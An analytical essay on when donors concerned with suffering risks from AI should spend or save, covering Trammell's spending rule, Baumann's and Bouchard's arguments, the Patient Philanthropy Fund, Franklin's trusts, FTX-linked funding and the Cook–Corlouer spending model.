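The rule uses the yearly return after inflation, $r$, and the philanthropic discount rate, $\delta$, which is the sum of the yearly chances of extinction, value drift and expropriation. It also uses $\eta$, which measures how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Doubling a year's spending divides the value of the last dollar spent by $2^\eta$, so that dollar does half as much good if $\eta$ is 1 and a quarter as much if $\eta$ is 2.

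On the best schedule, a funder can gain nothing by moving a dollar from one year to the next. A dollar held back for a year grows by $r$, but the funder has to count it for less by $\delta$. The value of the last dollar spent must therefore fall by $r-\delta$ a year, which happens if spending grows by $(r-\delta)/\eta$ a year. To afford that growth indefinitely, the fund has to begin by spending this share of its assets:

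$$r-\frac{r-\delta}{\eta}=\frac{\delta+r(\eta-1)}{\eta}.$$

Michael Dickens gives this version of the result in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* and credits it to Trammell, although Frank Ramsey published the underlying model in 1928.

Suppose a fund for suffering risks has $10 million, earns 5% and has a discount rate of 2%. If $\eta$ is 1, it should spend 2% in the first year, or $200,000, and raise that amount by about 3% a year. If $\eta$ is 2, the first-year share is 3.5%, because extra spending reaches weak projects sooner and there is less reason to save for bigger budgets later. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the formula gives −1%. Waiting another year would then always do more good, so the fund would never spend anything. A real fund would still spend, because something eventually stops the growth or makes the money useless, and the trustees would want to spend before then.

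| Discount rate | Yearly share if $\eta$ = 0.5 | If $\eta$ = 1 | If $\eta$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Nothing yet | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| 2% | Nothing yet | 2% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 7.5% |

Trammell's rule of thumb for an ordinary period of history is the middle case, in which the share of assets spent each year equals the discount rate. He estimated that the effective altruism movement was spending about 5% of its assets a year, which he thought was slightly high. He also thought there was about a one-in-three chance that within five years he would decide he should have recommended less saving.

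Trammell counts a movement's future income, including donations that supporters have pledged but not yet made, as part of its assets. A research group with little in the bank and many committed donors might therefore have to use most of its cash to spend even 2% of its assets.

The rule also assumes a constant discount rate, which is doubtful if most of the danger of lock-in falls within a few years. Dickens found that funders should spend more while the rate is high, but that two reasonable models give different answers for how much more. In one, a temporarily high rate raises today's spending only from 0.10% of assets to 0.11% in Dickens's example. In the other, the funder spends at today's full discount rate.

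### Impatience and other funders

Trammell expects investment returns to exceed the rising cost of doing good because people value their own future wellbeing less than their present wellbeing. Suppose shares return 6% a year, and giving someone the same benefit costs 4% more each year because people are getting richer. Anyone could then gain by saving more, so people who choose not to must be counting their wellbeing next year about 2% less than their wellbeing now. A philanthropist who isn't impatient in this way can do about 2% more good for each year of waiting.

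The right to own property in the distant future can be cheap. According to Trammell's interview, a 100-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the property outright, so the right to it from year 100 onwards costs only about 10% of the full price. This implies a discount rate of 2.3% a year.

The victims of suffering risks are mostly not investors, so their impatience can't explain why helping them later should be cheaper. But other investors' impatience lets a patient fund own a growing share of the world's wealth, which matters if influence over AI goes to whoever spends most. If the fund's returns exceed economic growth by two percentage points a year, its share becomes 1.8 times as large in 30 years and 52 times as large in 200.

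The spending rule changes when a cause has other funders. Suppose a patient fund and an impatient fund each have $10 million and earn 5%, and that $\eta$ is 1. The patient fund's discount rate is 2% and the impatient fund's is 10%. If the patient trustees controlled all $20 million, they would spend $400,000 this year. But the impatient fund is already spending $1 million, so the patient trustees should spend nothing. After 14 years the impatient fund has shrunk to $5 million and spends $500,000 a year, while the patient fund has grown to $20 million. That $500,000 is 2% of the combined $25 million, so the patient trustees can start to contribute.

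With discount rates of 0.5% and 4%, the same calculation gives a wait of 49 years. In a comment on *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current…*, a forum post about the interview, Trammell guessed about 50 years for a perfectly patient funder alongside an equally rich one with ordinary human impatience. He guessed a thousand years for a fund that wants to raise human consumption in general. Suffering risks are a narrow field, so a patient fund could dominate it comparatively soon. But if the AI transition may arrive within 14 years, trustees who plan to spend nothing until then have chosen far too low a discount rate.

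The example assumes that the impatient funder ignores the patient one. Trammell warned that when one altruist saves a dollar, another with the same aims may respond by spending a dollar more. He suggested that patient funders reward others for waiting, for instance by promising to match whatever they spend on the cause 20 years from now.

### What savings can earn

Baumann's *Thoughts on patient philanthropy* (2020) begins by questioning whether people's impatience keeps interest rates high. In August 2020 the interest rate on safe assets was arguably below expected inflation, but if nearly everyone is impatient, lenders should demand more than that. Baumann suspected that many wealthy people save because they have nothing they want to buy, and noted that central banks also hold rates down. Being willing to wait for centuries doesn't help much either, because the return over 200 years is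 the product of the returns over ten 20-year periods, and people who are patient for only a few decades can drive those returns down.

Dickens replied that low rates today don't necessarily rule out safe investments, since rates might rise and the long-run average might be high enough. Dickens admitted having no explanation for why rates were near zero or negative after inflation. Baumann answered that 30-year bonds were paying only 1–2%, and a 100-year Austrian bond 0.88%, so investors evidently didn't expect rates to rise much.

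Those investors were wrong. Central banks raised rates sharply from 2022, and the Austrian bond lost more than half its market value. In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% above inflation. That is about enough to offset a 0.5% yearly chance of loss and 2% value drift, which safe assets could not do in 2020. A saver who wants to do better than break even still has to take risks.

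Baumann expected a global portfolio of shares to return about 5% a year before inflation. This was lower than historical returns of up to 10% because those figures leave out markets that collapsed, American shares were already expensive, and low interest rates tend to mean low returns on shares. The last reason has weakened since 2020.

The average return overstates what a risky investment is worth to anyone who would suffer more from losing money than they would benefit from gaining the same amount. Baumann therefore used the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that an investor would value as highly as the risky one. Suppose money grows by an uncertain factor $R$ in a year, and $\ln R$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An investor with risk aversion $\gamma$ values the result at $R^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. The average of $R^{1-\gamma}$ is

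$$\exp\!\left((1-\gamma)\mu+\tfrac{(1-\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{2}\right).$$

A guaranteed return $c$ is equally good if $(1+c)^{1-\gamma}$ equals that average. Taking the root gives

$$c=\exp\!\left(\mu+\tfrac{(1-\gamma)\sigma^2}{2}\right)-1.$$

When $\gamma$ is 0, this is just the expected return. When $\gamma$ is 1, the case of logarithmic value, the $\sigma^2$ term disappears.

In Baumann's first example, a bold investor with $\gamma=0.5$ borrows enough to double their stake in the stock market, so that $\mu=0.02$ and $\sigma=0.4$. The expected return is $e^{0.10}-1$, or 10.5%, and the certainty equivalent is $e^{0.06}-1$, or 6.2% (Baumann gives 6.1%). In the second example, a cautious investor with $\gamma=1$ borrows nothing, so that $\mu=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.2$. The expected return is 5.1% and the certainty equivalent is 3.0%. The table applies the formula to both portfolios at several levels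 of risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | No borrowing | Stake doubled by borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | −5.8% |

Borrowing helps the bold investor but hurts the cautious investor and anyone with lower returns. These returns are also before inflation. At 2% inflation, the bold investor's 6.2% falls to about 4.1% and the cautious investor's 3.0% to about 1%. For a 30-year wait with 2% drift and a 0.5% chance of loss, the break-even rule then gives a leverage ratio of roughly 0.64 for the bold investor and 1.6 for the cautious one, so Baumann's two examples can lead to opposite decisions.

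A donor who is one of many can take more investment risk than a sole funder only if the other donors' investments hold their value when the donor's own fall. If all funders of work on suffering risks own the same technology shares, each should be about as cautious as a sole funder.

### Why the hinge of history depends on values

Baumann argued that people can usually do more about a risk in the years, or perhaps decades, before it materialises than a very long time in advance. Serious suffering risks require mature technology, perhaps following transformative AI, so in 2020 Baumann thought they were arguably far away. It therefore made sense to build up money, people and knowledge until it was clearer how such risks arise and how to prevent them. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the stock market. Baumann added that research into priorities had allegedly failed to find any clearly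 very effective intervention, which is another reason not to hurry.

People who mainly fear extinction have more reason to spend now if they think it could happen soon. Baumann concluded that the timing of the hinge of history depends on one's values, and that it probably comes later for people who want to reduce suffering.

Two donors can agree on every forecast and still be right to act at different times. Suppose both expect engineered diseases to be most dangerous this decade, conflict between AI systems to be most dangerous in the 2050s, and savings to double in 30 years. For the donor who wants to prevent extinction, leverage falls from 10 now to 4 in 30 years. Doubling the money makes up for only part of the fall, so that donor should spend now. For the donor who wants to prevent suffering, leverage rises from 3 to 9, so waiting and spending twice the money prevents six times as much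 suffering.

Suffering can be locked in long before it occurs, which makes it unclear when a risk materialises. If AI systems make commitments during the AI transition that later generations can't undo, the decisive years for preventing suffering are almost the same as those for preventing extinction by AI, and Baumann's gap between the two hinges mostly disappears. The gap remains for risks that depend on later choices, such as how a spacefaring civilisation treats the minds it creates, provided those choices are still open after the transition.

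In 2020 Baumann treated an early AI transition as a possible exception, in which leverage would be extremely high for many value systems and investing would arguably make little sense. Many forecasters now expect transformative AI within years, so the exception has become the main case. Someone who accepts those forecasts can agree with all of Baumann's reasoning and still reject the advice to wait.

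Even people who expect a hinge soon may have reason to save some of their money. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively recommends that both patient and urgent longtermists spend at current margins, but it presents a slightly stronger case for saving to the urgent ones. One possible reason is that someone who expects the decisive years around 2030 can hold money until then with little risk that its purpose will drift, whereas a fund meant to last centuries could lose its aims, so patient longtermists may get more from building a movement.

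### Baumann's reasons for spending sooner

Apart from early AI, Baumann considered whether a harmful political or social pattern might become entrenched over the next few decades and cause vast suffering much later. He concluded in 2020 that nobody could identify clear examples of such patterns or promising ways to influence them. The candidate interventions were broad: reducing malevolence, persuading people to care about more kinds of beings, and improving political systems.

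That answer is weaker in 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk now has more specific candidates, including commitments by AI systems that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and training that gives models spiteful characters. Researchers can run experiments on both, but they have not yet shown that changing today's models would affect the behavior of much more capable systems. A donor could therefore still reasonably hold some money back until there is more evidence.

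Baumann thought the best argument for spending now might be that suffering risks receive so little money. If the field grows, it may never be this neglected again, and early donors will have had first choice of projects. Suppose the field's yearly funding triples over ten years and Trammell's $\eta$ is 1. An extra dollar would then do a third as much good as it does today. Savings that earn 5% a year would grow only 1.63-fold in that time, so a dollar saved would do about 54% as much good as a dollar spent today.

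Tripling would not take much, because the field is so small. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post from December 2025, describes people in the AI industry who were earning enormous sums and planned to give some of the money to effective altruist causes. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic's shareholders would soon be able to sell their shares, perhaps through a public offering in 2026. If even a few of these donors care about suffering risks, Baumann's prediction could come true quickly.

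But new donors may not care about suffering risks, and the field can be short of money even when the wider movement has plenty. The Center on Long-Term Risk was cutting its budget in 2022, a year that began with more money in effective altruism than ever before. According to the post about AI wealth, people were just getting used to that abundance when FTX collapsed. A donor who spends everything now, expecting others to replace the money soon, is taking a risk too. And if the field can't find enough researchers, it might not be able to use a sudden tripling of its funds.

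Baumann adds in an appendix that savings might lose their value when they are most needed. A world war would probably make shares collapse, and governments that needed money might take what was left. During the two world wars, governments did this through taxes, inflation and forced loans they never repaid. If such crises also offer unusual chances to prevent suffering, a fund should hold safer assets, which makes waiting less profitable.

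In a long peace, by contrast, savings would grow but charities might already have enough money. A sudden acceleration of growth through AI might raise both returns and leverage, which would favour owning shares. Baumann reached no clear overall conclusion. AI wealth is a concrete example of the problem, because the donors' shares will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly. If progress stalls, their donations may stop just when suffering reducers learn they have decades left to prepare. Money saved outside the AI industry would then be especially useful.

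Baumann recommended investing both in financial assets and in research and movement building, partly because there were few urgent ways to reduce suffering risks directly. If more urgent, direct projects appear, the case for investing in financial assets weakens more than the case for training people, because the new projects need staff.

### General objections to patient philanthropy

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, criticised the idea with examples from global poverty. Suppose a donor gives $10 billion to poor people, who invest it at 7% for 100 years. They or their heirs end up with $8.68 trillion. If a foundation invests the money and hands it over in 2126, they end up with the same amount but have no control over it in the meantime. If poor people would rather spend the money on food and medicine today, that is probably because it helps them more.

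One commenter replied that most of the people alive in 2126 don't exist yet, and that giving money to their ancestors is a poor way to reach them because each generation will spend some of it. Trammell replied that people care too little about their later selves and their descendants, so a philanthropist should do what is best for all of them and be more patient than the living would like. Bouchard called a similar argument paternalistic.

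Donors trying to reduce suffering risks cannot give money directly to simulated minds in the distant future, and these minds have no ancestors who could receive it instead. The closest equivalent to giving directly to the poor is to give to researchers now and let them decide when to spend the money, since they may know more about timing than the donor does. This makes sense only if the donor trusts the researchers to keep the same aims.

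Bouchard's other main argument is that the cost of saving a life could rise faster than invested money grows. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion given to GiveWell's top charities today saves about 1,818,000 lives. Invested at 7% a year, it would grow to $8.68 trillion by 2126. But if poor countries are by then as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the money would save only 1,157,000 lives. That is a cost increase of about 7.5% a year, so the result depends on a difference of half a percentage point compounded over a century, and Bouchard acknowledges that the forecast of poor countries' growth is highly uncertain.

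Trammell answered that his argument implies that giving at some later date is probably better than giving now, until patient donors provide a large share of the funding. It doesn't imply that waiting exactly 100 years is better. This makes the claim harder to refute with an example, but also less useful to a donor who doesn't know the date. For donors concerned with suffering risks, the latest sensible date may be the onset of lock-in, but they don't know when that will be either.

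Bouchard also doubts that a foundation could carry out a plan made a century earlier, and cites the philosopher David Thorstad's observation that most Western democracies prohibit patient philanthropy. Bouchard thinks that if such foundations grew as large as their supporters hope, governments would almost certainly ban them, and that without a ban they would help create a plutocracy. These objections are much weaker against a fund that plans to close within 20 years than against one meant to gain a large share of the world's wealth through compound growth, because public resistance would grow with the fund.

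Another complaint is that savers take advantage of other people's work. Someone who waits for a cause to become popular before supporting it may achieve more per dollar, but only because others paid for the unpopular years. A commenter defended waiting with the example of a donor who has $1 million for a cause that almost nobody cares about. Spending the money now might fund a few grants and leave nothing lasting. The same money would be worth $29 million after 50 years invested at 7%, which might be enough to found a field that could survive without the donor.

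This is a fair description of the choice facing the first people who worried about suffering risks, and their experience favours Bouchard. The Center on Long-Term Risk started small, and within a few years its advice had helped direct far larger grants to research on cooperative AI. The commenter's argument also requires large sums to do more good per dollar than small ones, at least up to some threshold. Trammell's formula assumes the opposite, so a donor can't consistently use both arguments for waiting.

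Bouchard's broadest objection is that the case for patience depends on numbers nobody can know, such as how quickly a foundation will decline. Bouchard thinks people should stop, or at least proceed with great caution, when an argument depends on such a number. Trammell said he had considered many of these uncertainties and thought they probably didn't outweigh his main point about impatience. For suffering risks, the future leverage ratio is one of these unknowable numbers. But a donor who spends now is also relying on a guess about that ratio, so refusing to guess doesn't favour either choice.

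Some patient funds are meant mainly as a reserve for emergencies and rare opportunities. Bouchard thinks this is unnecessary, because donors can keep their own money until they need it, and governments and other foundations can redirect theirs. The commenter doubted that big foundations would move fast enough, and pointed out that money in a donor's own account isn't irrevocably committed to charity. There is more reason to doubt other funders when it comes to suffering risks. Many governments would pay to stop an engineered disease that had begun to spread, but only a handful of funders would see it as an emergency if a company were about to deploy an AI system that might carry out threats by causing suffering. Those funders would need money they could spend within weeks.

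## 2020–2026: Funds that waited, and what became of their money

Founders Pledge opened a reserve of this kind in 2021. In 2020, it had tried to estimate whether donors do more good by waiting, using the example of an imaginary donor who could give away $1 million immediately or invest it in shares for ten years first. It multiplied three estimates: how much the money would grow, how much of it would still reach good projects, and how much better or worse the best projects would be by then.

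| Mary's aim | Chance that waiting does more good | Average good done, compared with giving now |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the long-run future | 70% | 9 times |
| Reducing animal suffering | 60% | 4.2 times |
| Helping people alive today | 50% | 2.1 times |

For the long-run future, the 90% range ran from a tenth as much good to nearly 40 times as much. A lognormal distribution with that range, a common choice for quantities that multiply together, has a median of 2 and an average of about 10. More than half of that average comes from the best 5% of outcomes. So in a typical case Mary would do about twice as much good, roughly the gain from a decade of stock-market growth before inflation. The ninefold average depends heavily on a small chance that somebody finds a vastly better use for her money.

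That small chance comes from a survey. Many of the experts Founders Pledge consulted thought a decade of learning might make the best opportunities more than ten times as cost-effective. Others disagreed, and Founders Pledge acknowledged that its sample and method had important limitations. If the ninefold average were right, waiting would be better even with an 85% chance that lock-in would make the money worthless within the decade. That conclusion is too strong to rest on a survey.

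Founders Pledge also left "investment-like" giving out of the comparison, such as persuading other people to save for the same causes. A reader of the EA Forum version of *Investing to give* asked why a donor who expects such valuable insights shouldn't pay for the research and get them sooner. The objection is especially strong for suffering risks, because so few groups study them that much of the learning may not happen unless donors like Mary pay for it.

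### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge concluded only that waiting was plausibly better and that its members should consider it for part of their giving. In November 2021 it launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund with $1 million from early supporters. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes the fund as a special trust inside Founders Pledge's British charity. The trustees must therefore use the money for its stated purpose, which is safeguarding and improving the long-term future. This is a better safeguard than a general duty to spend on charity, which would also allow unrelated spending such as repairing a cathedral roof. But a committee could spend everything on preventing extinction and still keep to the purpose, so the trust does little to protect a donor who cares mainly about suffering.

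The money is in a low-fee global index fund. A committee of five, including Philip Trammell and a former employee of the Center on Long-Term Risk, can make a large grant when an extraordinary need or opportunity arises. Otherwise the committee gives away less than 1% a year to stay in practice. Once the fund reaches $10 million, it plans to add other investments, such as private companies, which are hard for a smaller fund to buy. The fund will become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then.

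The Patient Philanthropy Fund is a long way from either figure. By November 2024, donations of £1.52 million had grown to £1.99 million, a gain of about 30% before inflation, according to Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024). Founders Pledge then hoped to reach $10 million within a couple of years, but in late 2026 its *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page gave the balance as $3,249,320. To have $10 million by November 2031, the fund would have to grow by about 25% a year, far more than shares normally return, so it needs new donors.

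The committee has made four grants, totalling about $12,000. The largest was $5,393 in 2025 to METR, which measures how quickly AI systems are becoming able to do longer tasks. That year, Founders Pledge's fund for urgent work on global catastrophic risks gave $1.67 million to ten organisations, according to its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025).

Spending so little may be reasonable. In Trammell's model, a small patient fund surrounded by richer, impatient ones should spend nothing until the others have run down their money, which assumes there is time for that to happen. In 2024 Founders Pledge acknowledged that experts now expected advanced AI sooner, and advised worried donors to split their giving between the patient fund and more immediate work. That advice makes sense for donors who doubt the forecasts, but it gives those who think the decisive years will be over before 2031 no reason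 to save.

Founders Pledge says a quiet year is what safeguarding the long-term future looks like. It may be right, but a fund that had already missed its best chance to act would have quiet years too. Donors could more easily tell the difference if the committee named in advance some events that would make it spend, such as a company preparing to deploy AI agents that can make binding threats.

### Franklin's two trusts

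Benjamin Franklin's bequests to Boston and Philadelphia are the best-known precedent. In 1784 the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour published a parody in which a Franklin-like character leaves money to grow for centuries and then pay for utopian projects. Franklin thanked him for the idea and used it in his will.

The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married craftsmen. Franklin calculated that each £1,000 would become £131,000 after a century. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave £31,000 to grow for another hundred years, by which time it would be worth about £4 million.

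| | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Sum left in 1790 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Sum in 1990 | $5 million | $2.3 million |
| Growth after inflation, first sum to last | 76 times | 35 times |
| Growth if nobody had spent any of it halfway | About 320 times | About 150 times |
| Yearly rate, allowing for that spending | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The 76-fold and 35-fold figures, which Hanson's blog used, leave out whatever the cities spent after the first century. The last two rows correct for this by assuming each city withdrew the share Franklin specified. The corrected growth is higher, but still slower than the American economy's and far below the 750,000-fold growth that Founders Pledge cited when introducing its three-year review. That figure matches 200 years of growth at 7%, the long-run return on American shares after inflation.

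Part of the shortfall came from Franklin's instructions. Craftsmen stopped serving the kind of apprenticeship he had in mind, and some borrowers never repaid. Boston's managers moved much of their money out of loans and into an account with a life insurance company, where they left it to compound. This departure from Franklin's instructions is part of the reason Boston ended up with twice as much as Philadelphia.

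Another reader of the Founders Pledge analysis wondered whether Franklin's money would have done more good if he had spent it on the best causes of his own time. Abolition is the obvious candidate, because Franklin was president of the Pennsylvania Abolition Society when he died. If he had left the £2,000 to help enslaved Americans but kept the 200-year delay, the money would have become available 125 years after the United States abolished slavery, too late to help them whatever return it had earned.

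### When governments take the money

Franklin's trusts were lucky to be in the United States. After the October Revolution of 1917, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russia's banks, and early in 1918 they cancelled the banks' shares and repudiated the old government's debts. An endowment invested in Russian government bonds and bank shares would have lost everything within months, however well its trustees had chosen them.

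An investor who also had money elsewhere would have lost little. If a fund had divided its money equally in 1900 among the 23 countries that Michael Dickens later examined, losing everything in Russia and China would have cost it 9% of its original stake, or less than 0.1% a year over 120 years.

The China Medical Board shows how this can work for a charity. The Rockefeller Foundation created the board to run a medical college in Beijing, which the Communist government nationalised in 1951. But the board kept its endowment in New York. It spent the income on medical schools in other parts of Asia, and the endowment made it possible for the board to return to China in 1980.

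Investing abroad helps less when a government objects to a fund's purpose. In medieval England, thousands of people left land or money to pay priests to pray for the dead, believing this would shorten their suffering in purgatory. Donors meant many of these endowments, called chantries, to last for ever. In 1547 Edward VI's Protestant government condemned the belief as superstition and took the property, much of which it sold to pay for wars.

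A chantry was meant to relieve the suffering of minds nobody could observe, and it lost its legal protection when the people in power stopped believing that those minds existed. A fund for simulated minds might face the same danger if a later government decided that such minds cannot suffer. Seizures of whole stock markets are therefore a poor guide to the risk to a fund with an unusual aim. The chantries' critics may also have been right that the prayers helped no one, in which case the founders' main mistake was to fund the prayers at all.

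Seizures also affect the returns a saver should expect. Investors often use American data because the records are long and good, but nobody knew in 1900 that the United States would have one of the most successful economies of the 20th century. Relying on its returns creates survivorship bias because it leaves out markets that failed. With a 30-year wait, 2% drift and a 0.5% chance of loss each year, a 7% return would justify waiting unless leverage fell by about 72%. That threshold drops to 51% with a 5% return and about 12% with a 3% return. An average that includes failed markets already accounts for expropriation, so a donor who uses one should not subtract it again.

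### Laws against saving for ever

Governments have also limited how long money can be left to accumulate. In 1797 the London merchant Peter Thellusson left about £600,000 to accumulate until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. People feared that one family would end up owning a large part of Britain, so in 1800 Parliament limited most accumulation to 21 years or a lifetime. The law did not apply to Thellusson's will, but his relatives fought over the will for decades, and legal fees and poor management consumed most of the growth.

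In 2009, Parliament dropped the limit on how long most new private trusts in England and Wales can accumulate income, but it kept one for charitable trusts. They generally can't accumulate income for more than 21 years unless a court or the charity regulator allows it. The limit applies to income such as dividends, but a rise in share prices normally counts as capital, so a charity can let those gains grow for longer.

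American law puts more pressure on savers. A private foundation must spend about 5% of its investment assets each year, so one that earns 5% after inflation cannot grow. Under Trammell's rule, a fund with a 2% discount rate would spend only 2%. *Investing with Purpose* (Binfarè and Zimmerschied, 2023) presents evidence that foundations take more investment risk because of this legal minimum, since a cautious portfolio would gradually shrink. But some foundations spend more than the minimum. Fortune (2025) reported that 44 foundations linked to signatories of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, paid out a median of 9.2% in 2023.

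The minimum is also less of an obstacle to capacity building than to saving money. A foundation can meet it by paying to train researchers who will do most of their useful work 15 years later. A donor-advised fund is more flexible for donors who want to hold cash until a crisis, because federal law sets no yearly minimum payout for each account.

### How one suffering-risk funder became rich

Macroscopic Ventures, the Swiss funder that backed the Cooperative AI Foundation, began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, it took the name Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million.

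One of its founders, Ruairi Donnelly, was chief of staff at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2019 FTX offered early employees its new digital token, FTT, for 5 cents, weeks before the public could buy it at an opening price of $1. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of salary as 11.2 million tokens and had FTX send them to the foundation as a grant. They were worth $11.2 million at the opening price.

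Two accounts based on the same *Wall Street Journal* reporting differ on how much the foundation made from the tokens. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* puts the profit from sales in 2019 and 2020 at "millions of dollars". CryptoPotato attributes most of the foundation's wealth to the tokens, which would mean more than $75 million of the $150 million it had after FTX collapsed. Both can be true if the foundation invested the early proceeds well or sold more tokens later, when the price was much higher. The sales made at least several million dollars, but the exact total isn't public.

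CryptoPotato and ChainCatcher both put the frozen sum at about $30 million, or 20% of the $150 million total. The $200 million total dates from before the collapse. Falling markets, grants or rough rounding could explain the difference between the two totals.

Donnelly tried to sell the foundation's claim for cents on the dollar. There seems to be no public record of whether anyone bought it. Fortune (2023) reported that FTX claims were selling for about 13 to 20 cents on the dollar in February 2023, so selling the $30 million claim then would have raised between $3.9 million and $6 million. Claims Journal's *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK* (2024) put the money available to creditors at $14.7–16.5 billion, and the plan promised most customers at least 118% of what FTX had owed them. At 118%, the foundation would be due about $35 million if it kept the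 claim and the bankruptcy estate accepted it in full.

Even this might not have made up for the delay. The judge valued each claim at prices on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy (Fortune, 2024). A customer who had owned Solana, another cryptocurrency, would receive dollars based on a price of $16 per coin, about 9% of the price in April 2024.

The foundation could absorb the loss because most of its money was elsewhere, including in Anthropic, whose first two major funding rounds it had joined. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million. Macroscopic Ventures said in a job advertisement that it would deploy up to $100 million in 2026. That figure covers investments as well as grants, and the work includes animal welfare and AI policy, so only part of the money will go to suffering risks.

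FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion. According to crypto.news, it would have been worth about $5 billion at Anthropic's 2025 valuation. The estate had a good investment but couldn't wait, because a patient investor also needs money that nobody else can demand at short notice, and the estate had creditors to repay.

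### What one lucky fund can show

If Donnelly had given the $562,000 directly to research on suffering risks in 2019, it would have covered about 15% of what the Center on Long-Term Risk and its parent charity planned to spend over three years. In 2025 alone, the foundation gave away more than 50 times the $562,000. The good done per dollar would have had to fall by about 98% between 2019 and 2025 for the early gift to do as much good as that one year of grants. The foundation has also kept its aims through seven years and two name changes, and still funds work on conflict between AI systems and on malevolent people.

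This doesn't show that waiting is a good policy for other donors. The first 20-fold gain took weeks and came from a staff discount. The same salary invested in ordinary shares at 10% a year would have been worth about $1 million by 2025. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that foundations with concentrated holdings earn higher returns but also take more risk, and people are much more likely to hear about the ones whose bets succeeded. If the tokens eventually produced $100 million, that would be about 180 times the original salary. But if fewer than one in 180 donors making a bet like this got that return, and the others lost everything, the group would lose money overall.

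Macroscopic made its large grants for research on cooperative AI when it was two years old, and its later grants went to fields that earlier donors had helped to create, so its record fits a mixed strategy at least as well as a patient one. A funder this large also affects the whole field. Founders Pledge warned that its advice to individuals was less valid for budgets above $100 million, because donors of that size noticeably change how much the world gives and saves. If Macroscopic stopped making grants for five years to invest the money, some of the researchers it hoped to fund later might have left the field by then.

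### The charities that repaid FTX

The many charities that received gifts from FTX in 2022 did much worse. An American bankruptcy estate can sue to recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed, and state laws often extend this period to four years. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken customers' money to cover risky bets, so the estate had strong grounds for asking charities to return the gifts.

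Effective Ventures, the group of charities that then included 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, returned $26.8 million to the FTX estate, as Robinson announced in *EV updates*. Its British arm returned $4.3 million of this, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024). The American arm also returned all its 2022 gifts, but the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. Large, established institutions also had to settle, including the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose share of two settlements was about $8 million, based on figures in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024).

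Donnelly's tokens predated the 2022 gifts, and his lawyer argued that they were unpaid wages and had never belonged to FTX. Macroscopic had also sold tokens and moved most of its wealth off the exchange before the collapse. None of these advantages came from waiting longer to help.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, had spent little of its $1.25 million grant. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the grant aside and return it. This was easy because other supporters were willing to replace the money. A charity that had already spent its grant on salaries kept the benefit of the work but had to repay the money out of donations meant for something else.

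Spending fast therefore doesn't protect a charity against this kind of loss, and saving only makes repayment easier. A charity with doubts about a donor could hold the gift until the estate's right to recover it would have expired. But a four-year delay might use up most of the time in which the money could help work on the AI transition.

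## 2022–2026: Spending schedules when the arrival of advanced AI is uncertain

A four-year delay matters much more if advanced AI is five years away than if it is 30 years away. Funders don't know when it will arrive, so they need a spending schedule that does reasonably well in either case. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in October 2022, presents a model for finding one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Cook later explained that the project began with the question of how fast to spend on suffering risks from AI, although the published results are about AI safety in general.

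Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. They roughly estimated that funders of work on suffering risks from AI were also spending 3%.

### How the Cook–Corlouer model works

The model has a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. The funder has money, $M$, a stock of research, $R$, and a stock of influence, $I$. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems under the funder's control. Influence is the funder's say over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or through legislation. Each year the funder spends $x_R$ on research and $x_I$ on influence and invests the rest. With a dot for the yearly rate of change, the three stocks follow these equations:

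$$\dot M = rM - x_R - x_I$$

$$\dot R = x_R^{\eta_R}R^{\alpha_R}+\lambda_R R$$

$$\dot I = c\,x_I^{\eta_I}I^{\alpha_I}+\lambda_I I$$

The exponents $\eta_R$ and $\eta_I$ set how quickly returns diminish. Cook guessed 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research or 15% more new influence. The $\alpha$ terms determine whether the same spending produces more progress as the existing stock of research or influence grows. Cook assumed that it does for influence but not for research. His reason for influence was that people with a good reputation gain more trust easily.

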